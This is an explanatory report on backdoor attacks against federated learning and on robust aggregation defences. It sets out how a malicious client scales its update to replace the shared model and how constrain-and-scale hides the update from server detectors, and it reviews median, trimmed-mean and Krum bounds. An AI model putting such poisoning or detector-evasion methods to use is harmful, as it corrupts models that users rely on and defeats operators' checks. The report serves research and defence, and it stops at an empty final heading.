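# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and robust aggregation as a defence

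## Federated learning, backdoors and Byzantine clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, such as a phone or a hospital, is called a *client*. A client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. Because the server has no access to the data or the training, a malicious client can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. *Robust aggregation*, one family of defences, replaces the server's plain average with a rule that limits how far a corrupt minority of clients can shift the result, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

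McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, *federated averaging*, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. What people type on their phones is the best data for training a keyboard to predict the next word, since chat messages read little like Wikipedia, but it also includes passwords and private conversations. Federated learning therefore leaves the data on the phone. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, adds that regulation can make it impractical to store some data, such as health records, centrally.

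Limited bandwidth also shaped the design of federated learning. Phones upload slowly (McMahan and colleagues assumed 1 MB per second or less) but compute quickly by comparison, so each client does a lot of training before it sends anything.

The server can sometimes learn private data from what a client sends back, even though the data itself stays on the device. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a very simple language model, the numbers a client sends can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Later designs therefore often add *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of what the clients send.

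### One round of federated averaging

A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Suppose there are N clients. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks K of the N clients at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of the K clients trains that model on its own data, usually in several passes, changing the parameters little by little so as to reduce the error.
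3. Each client sends back its *update*: the difference between the model it ended with and the model it started from.
4. The server adds up the K updates, multiplies the sum by η/N, and adds the result to the shared model.

In short: new model = old model + (η/N) × (sum of the K updates).

The factor η is the server's learning rate. If η equals N/K, the server moves the model by the full average of the updates; a smaller η moves it only part of the way. This form of the rule comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). The original version by McMahan and colleagues has no server learning rate. The server replaces the shared model with the average of the clients' models, giving more weight to clients with more data.

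Suppose a model has a single parameter, equal to 2.0, and let N = 100, K = 10 and η = 1. Nine clients send the updates −0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and a tenth client sends 0.02. The server multiplies their sum, 0.07, by η/N = 1/100, so the parameter moves by 0.0007, to 2.0007. This is a tenth of the average update, which is 0.007. With η = 10, the parameter would move by the full average, to 2.007.

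The updates partly cancel: ignoring signs, they add up to 0.21, three times the sum that reaches the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that honest updates cancel almost entirely as a model nears the end of its training. The tenth client has moved the model by 0.0002, and no step in the round checks the value it sends. If it had sent 5, the server would still have divided that by 100. An attacker who scales up an update far enough can make the shared model equal to one of the attacker's own. This attack is called *model replacement*.

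A real model differs from this one mainly in size. The image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, which sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, has 2.7 million parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each. The example here also uses their settings of 100 clients, ten per round, and η = 1. Researchers still use this set-up. *FedBAP* (2025), which proposes a backdoor defence, also has 100 clients and picks a tenth of them each round.

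McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks produces a useful model. They used two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones. Federated learning resembles the second case because every client starts the round from the same shared model.

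### Why honest clients disagree

Much of statistics assumes that data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), which would mean that every client's data are a random sample from one common source. Data on phones violate this assumption because each person's messages represent that person rather than all users, and some people type far more than others. Data drawn from a different distribution for each client are called *heterogeneous*.

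Researchers usually imitate heterogeneity by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images using a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random unequal shares, so one client might hold many ships and hardly any frogs. *FedBAP* uses the same method with the same parameter, 0.9. This method is convenient, but it mostly varies how often each class appears, while two real phone owners may also photograph different-looking cars.

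Clients with small and unusual datasets produce models that fit their own data too closely and drift away from the shared model. In the one-parameter example, the client that sent 0.05 may be honest and just have unusual pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that the server should accept updates far from the rest, because the purpose of federated learning is to learn from diverse data, and that an attacker can hide among these updates.

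### What a backdoor is

A backdoor's *trigger* is the feature of an input that sets it off. The earliest triggers were patterns that the attacker adds to the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to BadNets, a system from 2017. Its makers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

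A backdoor in federated learning can work without the attacker controlling the inputs at test time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrate on what they call semantic backdoors, whose triggers can occur naturally. In their image experiments, the model was to label green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall as birds. An ordinary user who photographs a green car sets off such a backdoor unawares. In their keyboard experiments, the trigger was the beginning of a sentence, and the model was to suggest a particular last word, such as a brand name. Vassilev and colleagues state that a backdoor attack requires control over the inputs at test time as well as over training, because someone has to add the patch. Semantic backdoors need no patch, so this requirement is too narrow for federated learning.

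Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that degrade a model on all kinds of inputs as attacks on *availability*. Operators can usually detect these attacks because ordinary accuracy falls, and in federated learning they tend to require a large percentage of corrupt clients. A backdoor instead violates *integrity*. The model gives the attacker's answer only when the trigger is present and otherwise works normally, so a routine accuracy test does not detect the backdoor.

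Sources differ on whether backdoors count as "targeted poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that change the model's answers on a few particular inputs without a trigger, while the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) includes backdoors.

How the attacker inserts the backdoor also matters. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with training examples, and the prescribed training procedure then produces the backdoor. In *model poisoning*, the attacker manipulates the model itself, which in federated learning means the update. A malicious client can do either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that it controls its own data, its training procedure and the numbers it submits, and can change tactics from round to round, but that it controls neither the server's rule nor the training of honest clients. In the example, a client that trains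 normally on mislabelled green cars might send a number its software computed, such as 0.03, while a client that manipulates its update can send any number. Defences that look for implausible numbers therefore have much more evidence to use against manipulated updates.

### Two measures of success

*Attack success rate* is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output (Bagdasaryan and colleagues call it backdoor accuracy). *Main-task accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without losing much main-task accuracy.

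Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested a patch of pixels as a trigger, again with "bird" as the target. Ordinary data poisoning failed completely, but backdoor accuracy was still 10% because a tenth of the images were of birds anyway. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which presents a defence named FedMAST, avoids this problem by testing only on images whose true label is not the target. For the semantic triggers, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 test images, but these were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so a score near 100% is weaker evidence about green cars in general than the number of images suggests.

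*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks on federated learning, reports both the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of an attack and the highest rate in any round. A backdoor that succeeds briefly and then fades will have a high peak and a low average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still count such a backdoor as a success, arguing that a security hole is dangerous even if somebody later patches it. To separate the harm done by a defence from the harm done by the attack, *BackFed* measures the main-task accuracy of a model trained with the defence switched on and no attacker present.

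### Byzantine clients

The mathematical work on defences mostly leaves backdoors aside and speaks of *Byzantine* clients. The word goes back to Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who were studying how a computer system can survive faulty parts that send conflicting information to the rest. They pictured generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". (The generals were Albanian at first. Lamport recalls that he changed this when Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania who might take offence.)

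Lamport and colleagues set two conditions: the loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. If messages are oral, so that a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, no method works unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. That threshold does not carry over directly to federated learning, where a single server, if honest, collects and combines all the messages. The second condition still applies. To meet it, Lamport and colleagues proposed combining the generals' opinions with a robust method, such as a majority vote or a median. A few traitors can change the result of a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither choice is bad.

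"The Byzantine Generals Problem" does not try to define a bad plan in general, and notes that doing so would be hard. In federated learning the definition matters a lot. A shared model is bad if it ends up far from the model the honest clients would have produced. An accurate model with a backdoor is also bad, even though it may be close to the model the honest clients would have produced.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, applied the idea to machine learning. In their setting, a fraction α of the machines is Byzantine. These machines may send any message, know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and collude. One such machine can skew a plain average by any amount. Yin and colleagues replace the average with the median of each parameter, or with a *trimmed mean*, which drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest.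 Their guarantees assume that the data are i.i.d., but data on phones, as McMahan and colleagues described them, are not.

"Byzantine client" is a worst-case category that covers clients that plant backdoors, clients that try to wreck the model, and faulty devices, such as a phone with a broken memory chip.

### Notation

Papers in this field use the same letters for different things, especially n and m. The left-hand column gives the symbols this report uses.

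| Symbol | Meaning | Yin and colleagues | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | McMahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | clients in all | m | n | K |
| K | clients chosen each round | all m take part | m | a fraction C of all clients |
| n | data points per client | n | no symbol | n with a subscript for the client |
| d | model parameters | d | no symbol | d |
| α | corrupt fraction of clients | α | no symbol | no symbol |
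| β | fraction trimmed at each end | β | no symbol | no symbol |
| η | server's learning rate | η | η | none; η is the clients' own rate |

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is and about what answers it.

- Bagdasaryan and colleagues hold that federated learning is vulnerable by its nature, because averaging lets a single client write a backdoor into the shared model.
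- Yin and colleagues stand for the view that a robust rule can bound the damage a corrupt minority does, at a cost in accuracy that one can work out in advance.
- Advocates of *clipping*, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit down to that limit, think that such a cap is enough against the attackers one should realistically expect.
- Those who build detectors, as in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, expect a backdoor to leave marks in the updates by which the server can find it and contain it.

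## The case that averaging lets one client plant a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the design of federated learning makes it vulnerable to backdoors. A system with thousands or millions of clients will include some malicious ones, because the operator cannot realistically keep them all out. The server cannot tell whether a client trained honestly or tampered with its update, and because it averages the updates it receives, every client directly influences the shared model's parameters.

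At the time, crowd-sourced training projects accepted anyone who ran the learning software, even a modified version, and existing frameworks did not check whether a client had trained as instructed. Secure aggregation also protects the attacker, because the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates and cannot trace an unusual value to the client that sent it.

In an early version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues call federated learning "fundamentally vulnerable" to backdoor attacks. In the abstract of the 2020 published version, they claim more narrowly that federated learning is exposed to an attack much more powerful than poisoning the training data alone, because the server cannot see how clients produce their updates. Their experiments mostly test this narrower claim.

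### An attacker with full control of a few clients

The argument assumes an attacker who has taken over one or a few phones, for example with malware that tampers with the learning software. This attacker has only a tiny fraction of the training data but controls everything the compromised phones do with it, including the model updates they send. Earlier work on data poisoning assumed an attacker who controls a significant fraction of the training data.

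In their survey of poisoning attacks, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that such an attacker is also weakened by not knowing the distributions of the other clients' data. The attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed relies heavily on the attacker's control over its own client and needs little of the knowledge the attacker lacks.

The attacker wants high main-task accuracy, a high attack success rate, and a backdoor that stays in the shared model for many rounds after the attack. If the server can inspect individual updates, the attacker also wants its update to resemble the others.

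An attacker planting a backdoor, like the honest clients, wants the model to be accurate, because a model that does not work is unlikely to be deployed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticise the research on Byzantine clients on this point. Its experiments typically have a corrupt client send random or sign-flipped parameters to wreck the training. An aggregation rule that stops such a client may do little against one that plants a backdoor while keeping the model accurate.

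### Natural triggers and added triggers

Bagdasaryan and colleagues focus on triggers that occur naturally, such as racing stripes on a car, and give less attention to added pixel patterns. They conclude that a pixel-pattern backdoor is strictly weaker than an attack on the input, because the attacker must tamper with the training and later alter the input as well. An attacker who can alter the input could leave the training alone and use an *adversarial example*, which is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a normal model misclassifies it.

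The argument works particularly well for federated learning, because an attacker needs the model or a good imitation of it to compute an adversarial example, and the server sends the current model to every client it picks.

A natural trigger avoids this objection because it works on unaltered inputs. But the attacker can only use features that occur naturally, and other clients' data may contain the same features.

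Researchers still divide triggers in this way. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), on language models that many clients jointly train to follow instructions, separates natural triggers from those an adversary injects. It also questions the usual focus on a malicious minority, since poisoned examples can end up in honest clients' datasets.

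### Why plain data poisoning does poorly

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare their attack with a simpler one, which they call the naive approach. The attacker trains on a mixture of correctly labelled examples and trigger examples with the wrong label, then sends the resulting update unchanged. The correctly labelled examples help the model learn to tell them apart from the trigger examples.

In the earlier one-parameter model, the parameter is 2.0, N = 100, K = 10 and η = 1, and this time the tenth client is an attacker whose backdoor works when the parameter is 2.3. The attacker trains its copy of the model to 2.3 and sends an update of 0.3. The other nine updates add up to 0.05. The server multiplies the total of 0.35 by 1/100, which moves the parameter to 2.0035, about 1% of the way to the attacker's goal. In the next round the server will probably pick ten honest clients, whose updates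 can undo this change.

Averaging therefore gives some protection against a client that only poisons its data. The attack works only if the server picks the attacker often, and even then the backdoor develops slowly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that synchronised stochastic gradient descent, an older kind of distributed training, lacks this protection. Its server applies participants' updates directly to the shared model, so poisoning the data is enough to break it immediately.

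### Model replacement

An attacker who knows that the server will shrink its update can enlarge the update beforehand. Let G be the current shared model, X the model the attacker wants, A the attacker's update, and S the sum of the honest updates in the round. The server computes:

new model = G + (η/N) × (S + A)

The attacker wants the new model to equal X. Solving for A gives:

A = (N/η) × (X − G) − S

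The attacker knows G, because the server sent it, and X, because the attacker trained it. It does not know S. But honest updates nearly cancel when the model is close to the end of its training, so S is close to zero and the attacker can leave it out:

A ≈ (N/η) × (X − G)

The attacker trains a model with the backdoor, takes the difference between that model and the shared one, and multiplies it by N/η.

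In the example, N/η is 100 and X − G is 0.3, so the attacker sends 30. The ten updates add up to 30.05. The server multiplies this sum by 1/100 and adds the result to the parameter, which becomes 2.3005. The nine honest updates move the parameter only 0.0005 past the attacker's target.

The factor the attacker needs need not grow with the number of clients in the system. If the server moves the model by the full average of the updates, then η = N/K and the factor N/η is K, the number of clients in the round. If the server picks 100 clients in each round, the attacker needs a factor of 100 whether the system has a thousand phones or a million. The server is less likely to pick any particular client in a larger system, however.

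The attacker does not need the exact factor either, so one who does not know N or η can estimate it. In one word-prediction experiment, where N/η was 100, scaling by 100 brought backdoor accuracy to 100%. Smaller factors also gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

The one-parameter model is misleading because it has no spare capacity. If 2.0 is the best value for ordinary inputs, a model at 2.3 will do worse on them, and the operator may notice. A neural network with millions of parameters has far more capacity than its task requires, so X can contain a backdoor and still produce much the same outputs as G on ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard this spare capacity as the root cause of the vulnerability to backdoors.

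Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues studied a similar attack at about the same time, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). They also had a single malicious client enlarge its update to outweigh the others. Their attacker wanted the model to misclassify a few chosen inputs, whereas a backdoor affects every input with the trigger.

A later paper, *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), isolates the effect of the scaling. One client attacked in one round, using small pixel patterns as triggers. On images of handwritten digits, backdoor accuracy averaged 0.35% without scaling and 98.94% when the client multiplied its update by 100.

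Their exact figures deserve some caution. The scaled results for two of their four datasets are identical for all eight triggers, which looks like a copying error. Their formula would also require a scaling factor of at least 1,000 at the server learning rate they report, 0.01. Still, the gap between the scaled and unscaled attacks is so wide on all four datasets that scaling very probably caused it.

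### The main experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on the CIFAR-10 image task, with 100 clients and ten per round, and on next-word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users as clients and 100 per round. The Reddit task is closer to the keyboards for which Google designed federated learning, and its data are naturally heterogeneous because each client has one person's posts.

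On both tasks, one malicious update in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%. The word-prediction model normally guesses the next word correctly at most about 20% of the time, because most sentences can continue in many ways. The backdoor is much easier to learn because the attacker's sentence always has the same ending in the attacker's training data.

One update can also carry several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained one model on ten trigger sentences and submitted it once. The shared model then reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each of the ten, while its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The extra backdoors required a larger update.

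Model replacement also worked with a pixel pattern, where data poisoning had failed completely. But the attacker had to train on 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer the model tended to label most inputs as birds. The average client in this set-up has only 500. An attacker could collect more images elsewhere, but this result does not fit well with the idea of an attacker who holds only a small share of the data.

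Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested attackers who control a fixed share of the clients and attack whenever the server picks one of them. They averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. The last column below is calculated from their settings.

| Task and result | Attack | Share of clients the attacker controls | Expected malicious updates in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, equally high backdoor accuracy | Model replacement | 1% | 10 |
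| | Data poisoning | 20% | 200 |
| Words, 50% backdoor accuracy | Model replacement | 0.01% | 1 |
| | Data poisoning | 2.5% | 250 |

An attacker with 0.01% of the clients has about eight, and the server would pick one of the eight about once in 100 rounds. The 50% average for words therefore probably combines rounds before the attack, when the backdoor did not exist yet, with rounds after it, when the model gave the attacker's word nearly every time.

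Bagdasaryan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for data poisoning on word prediction. Their results section gives 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, while their introduction gives 400 out of 80,000, which is 0.5%. An early version gives 4,000, and the abstract published in 2020 gives no number. Depending on the figure, data poisoning needed 50, 250 or 500 times as many clients as model replacement. The results section is the most natural place to look for the right figure, but model replacement is much stronger under all three.

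### Why late backdoors last longer

A malicious client cannot choose when the server picks it, but it can behave honestly until a good time to attack. To find out when that is, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor at different points in a training run of 10,000 rounds. The backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000, when the model was nearing convergence, tended to last a long time.

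"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" explains why a backdoor planted late in training lasts longer than one planted early. Early on, the honest clients all teach the model the same things, such as frequent words or common shapes in images. Their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change, which overwrites the parameters that encode the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out.

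Invented numbers for the one-parameter model illustrate this. Suppose every honest client sends about 0.5 early in training. Ten of them together move the parameter by 0.05 per round, so after six rounds they have shifted it by 0.3, as much as the attacker did. Late in training, the ten updates from the first example moved it by 0.0007. At that rate, a shift of 0.3 would take more than 400 rounds, even if every round pushed in the same direction.

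Honest updates cancel out, which helps the attacker by making the formula for A accurate and by leaving the backdoor in place afterwards. In the word-prediction task, a rare trigger also helps, because honest training rarely changes the parameters associated with a sentence that hardly anyone types.

The attacker loses little by waiting until round 1,000, since 9,000 of the 10,000 rounds are still to come. The server picks 100 of the 83,293 clients each round, so a given client is picked about once every 833 rounds, and even a single phone would get around ten chances in the remaining rounds.

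### Updates that look ordinary

A server that can see individual updates could probably catch one that is 100 times its natural size. To evade detection, Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose a method they call *constrain-and-scale*. The attacker adds a penalty to its training objective for whatever the server's detector measures, then tries to train a model that has the backdoor, does its ordinary task well and passes the detector. They assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its method.

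How well an attacker can hide depends on the backdoor it wants to plant. For some trigger sentences, a model kept close to the shared model to avoid detection could not reach 100% backdoor accuracy, because averaging with the other updates cancelled the parameters that encoded the backdoor. For other sentences, the backdoored model was almost the same as the shared one even without that constraint.

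### Weak points in the evidence

The averaging rule implies that a client who may send any number can move the shared model anywhere, so this part of the case needs no experiment. The case also needs experiments to show that the resulting model can contain a useful backdoor while still working normally, and that the backdoor survives. The evidence on these two points has some gaps.

In the image experiments, only the attacker had training images with the trigger. No honest client had images of green cars labelled "car", so no honest update counteracted the backdoor. A real system with many users would probably include some with images of green cars. Nguyen and colleagues, summarising Bagdasaryan and colleagues, note that the success and persistence of a semantic backdoor depend on how often the trigger appears in other clients' data. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun and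 colleagues (2019) removed the attacker's advantage by giving honest clients correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack.

The condition is more realistic for word prediction, where an attacker can choose a sentence that almost nobody else types, but then almost nobody else will set off the backdoor. An attacker who wants to reach many users needs a common trigger, and honest clients are then more likely to have data that train the model to give the right answer. The experiments with rare triggers show that a backdoor can last, but they provide less evidence about how much harm it could do.

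The test images for the natural triggers also come from only three photographs, which is a very small sample. The attacker had not trained on these three, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of particular pictures, but it is hard to tell how much more general. A backdoor that worked on only half of all green cars would still have a one in eight chance of working on all three. The experiment with the pixel pattern does not have this weakness, because one can add the pattern to any image.

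The most important qualification is that the attacker's update is large. In the one-parameter example, the attacker sends 30, while no honest client sends more than 0.05. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the length of the scaled update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for several versions of the pasta sentence. The lengths ranged from 26.7 to 89.5, and the update was shorter when the trigger was rarer or the attacker's word more common. All exceed 15, the limit in one of their clipping tests.

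Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply by pointing to secure aggregation and the variety of honest updates. They also report that, among the existing defences they tried, Krum made the attack easier, while the median and clipping with added noise reduced ordinary accuracy.

The attack is harder, however, when the attacker has to keep its updates within the normal range. In a test that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe in an early version of the paper, the attacker controlled 5 of the 100 clients in a round and divided the change among them. The updates then looked normal, and backdoor accuracy reached 50%. A single client can reach almost 100% in a single round only if the server accepts updates of any size.

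## The case that robust aggregation bounds the damage at a known cost

Model replacement works because a single value can move an average by any amount. Supporters of robust aggregation want a rule under which a client that sends a value of 30 has no more influence than one that sends 0.05.

An aggregation rule can resist every attacker and still be useless. Yin and colleagues mention a server that outputs zero whatever the clients send, and so learns nothing. They therefore asked how accurate a model can be when some clients are corrupt, and which rules achieve that accuracy.

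### Four robust rules

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each parameter, or the average of the two middle values if K is even.

The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops the largest βK and the smallest βK values for each parameter and averages the rest.

If each update is a point in d-dimensional space, the *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With one parameter it is the same as the ordinary median, but with several it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three clients each want to raise a different parameter by 1, so they send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because for each parameter, two of the three clients sent 0. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average.

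In *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, the server assumes that at most f of the K clients are corrupt. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the lowest-scoring update unchanged.

In the one-parameter example, nine honest clients sent −0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The table shows each rule's result for three values from the tenth client. Krum is set to tolerate one corrupt client.

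| Rule | Honest client sends 0.02 | Attacker sends 30 | Attacker sends −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.007 | 3.005 | −2.995 |
| Median (also geometric median) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.0075 | 0.01125 | 0 |
| Krum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In this example, the server moves the parameter by a tenth of the combined value. With the median, the attacker who sends 30 therefore moves it from 2.0 to 2.001 instead of 2.3005.

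The attacker cannot do better with a different number. Any value above 0.05 has the same effect on the median and the trimmed mean as 30, and any value below −0.04 has the same effect as −30. Whatever the attacker sends, the median stays between 0.005 and 0.01, and the trimmed mean stays between 0 and 0.01125.

Krum gives the update 0.01 a score of 0.0035, the update 0 a score of 0.0036, and the attacker's 30 a score of about 6,300. But an attacker who sends 0.005 instead gets the lowest score, and Krum then returns the attacker's number without averaging it with anyone else's. This is harmless with one parameter, because 0.005 is an ordinary value, but with millions of parameters an update can be close to the others overall and still contain a backdoor. This probably explains why Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier.

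### What the guarantees assume

Yin and colleagues analyse a simpler procedure than federated averaging. All clients take part in every round, so N equals K, and each client keeps the same n data points throughout. Each client sends the server a *gradient* rather than a trained model. The gradient is a list of d numbers that give how fast the error on the client's data changes as each parameter increases. The server combines the gradients with the median or the trimmed mean, then moves the parameters a step in the direction that reduces the error.

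The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The data are i.i.d., which data on phones are not.
- The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is smooth, so a small change in the parameters changes the gradient only a little.
- For the median, the gradients of individual data points have limited variance and limited skewness, which measures how lopsided their distribution is.
- For the trimmed mean, the gradients are *sub-exponential*, which means that extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast as they get larger. This is a stronger condition than limited skewness.
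- For the trimmed mean, β is at least α and less than one half.

To set β, the operator needs an upper limit on the share of corrupt clients, and a limit that is much too high weakens the guarantee. The median doesn't need this limit.

The condition β ≥ α must hold in every round, which is harder to ensure if the server picks clients at random. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are corrupt, the server picks ten per round, and β is 0.1. On average one of the ten is corrupt, but in about 26% of rounds two or more are. If two corrupt clients send 30, the trimmed mean drops only one of these values, so the result is about 3.75 and the attack succeeds. With β = 0.3, the corrupt clients outnumber the values trimmed at one end in fewer than 1% of rounds, but the server averages only the middle four of the ten values.

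### How large the error can get

The clearest results are for losses that are *strongly convex*, which means bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point and at least some curvature everywhere. For these losses, Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the trained model and the best possible one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the bounds are:

trimmed mean: α/√n + 1/√(nK)

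median: α/√n + 1/√(nK) + 1/n

The bound for the trimmed mean assumes that β is a fixed multiple of α. Otherwise its first term is β/√n.

Training for more rounds does not reduce this error. In each round, a step along the true gradient would shrink the distance to the best model by a certain percentage, while the aggregation rule's error can add a certain amount. If the step removes 10% of the distance and the error adds 0.001, the distance settles at 0.01, because 10% of 0.01 is 0.001.

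In *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021) use the same two rules in a method that needs fewer rounds of communication, and explain where each term comes from.

The term α/√n is the effect of the corrupt clients. If single data points have a standard deviation of 1, an honest client's average over n of them differs from the true average by about 1/√n, and a corrupt value within this spread looks like an honest one. Suppose ten of 100 clients are corrupt and all send huge numbers. With 100 data points per client, the honest values have a standard deviation of 0.1. The median of all 100 values then lies at about the 56th percentile of the honest ones instead of the 50th. If the honest values are normally distributed, this shifts the median by 0.014, close to the 0.01 that α/√n gives. The same attack shifts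 the 10% trimmed mean by about 0.021, because the server drops the ten lowest honest values along with the ten corrupt ones. Both rules have an α/√n term, with different constants.

The term 1/√(nK) is ordinary sampling error. Averaging over K clients reduces the error of a single client, 1/√n, by a factor of √K.

The term 1/n appears because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Suppose one data point in ten pushes a parameter by 10 and the others don't move it. The true mean is 1, but if every client had a single data point, the median would be 0 however many clients took part. Averages over more data points are less lopsided, so this error shrinks quickly as n grows. Trimming causes a similar error, but the term β/√n already covers it.

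### Why no rule can do much better

Yin and colleagues also prove that, with normally distributed data, the error of every possible rule is at least of order α/√n + 1/√(nK). The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible rate for strongly convex losses. The median has it too if each client has at least about as many data points as there are clients, because 1/n is then no larger than 1/√(nK).

The sampling error would remain even if the server held all the data and every client were honest. The proof that the term α/√n is also unavoidable uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

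Suppose the true value of a parameter is either 0 or 0.028, and again let n = 100 and α = 0.1. If the true value is 0, honest clients report values scattered around 0, and the corrupt clients send values that would be more common if the true value were 0.028. If the true value is 0.028, the corrupt clients do the reverse. The two bell curves of honest values overlap so much that a tenth of the clients can make up the difference, and the server receives the same mix of values either way. Any rule therefore gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is off by at least 0.014 in at least one of them.

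The median also moved this far in the example with ten corrupt clients. With one normally distributed parameter and very many clients, no rule does better than the median against the worst possible attack.

Yin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as unavoidable. Their guarantee holds whatever numbers the corrupt clients send. A detector that checks for known signs of an attack has no such guarantee, since an attacker may avoid those signs.

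### More clients or more data per client

The bounds are awkward for federated learning, whose main attraction is its large number of clients. The table gives the three terms for α = 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Data points per client (n) | Clients (K) | Effect of corrupt clients, α/√n | Sampling error, 1/√(nK) | Skewness (median only), 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
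| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

With 100 times as many clients, the sampling error falls to a tenth, but the effect of the corrupt clients doesn't change, because they still make up 10% of the total and each honest client's estimate is as uncertain as before. With 100 times as much data per client, every term in the error bound falls.

The last two rows both describe a million data points, so with no corrupt clients a plain average would have the same error of about 0.001. With a tenth of the clients corrupt, the error bound is several times higher when the data are spread over 10,000 clients than when they are spread over 100. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a group of hospitals with many records each than to an operator of phones that each hold a little typed text. The operator cannot do much about this, because the amount of data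 per phone (n) depends on the users.

### Losses with many low points

Unlike a bowl-shaped loss, the loss of a neural network can have many low points, and also *saddle points*, where the loss is level but still falls in some directions. For such losses, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the true gradient is small. That point may be a saddle point with a much higher loss than the low points.

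Corrupt clients can exploit this, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) show in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Near a saddle point the honest gradients are close to zero, so even the small error that a robust rule permits can cancel them. Corrupt clients can then create a fake low point and keep the model there.

The remedy, ByzantinePGD, gives the parameters a random push whenever the combined gradient is small, then continues training for a while. If the model moves far enough away, it has escaped. Otherwise the server tries again, several times if needed, before accepting the point as a real low point. ByzantinePGD guarantees that the model ends up close to a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points. A network can have many such minima, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one the model reaches or whether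 the resulting model contains a backdoor.

### The cost when nobody attacks

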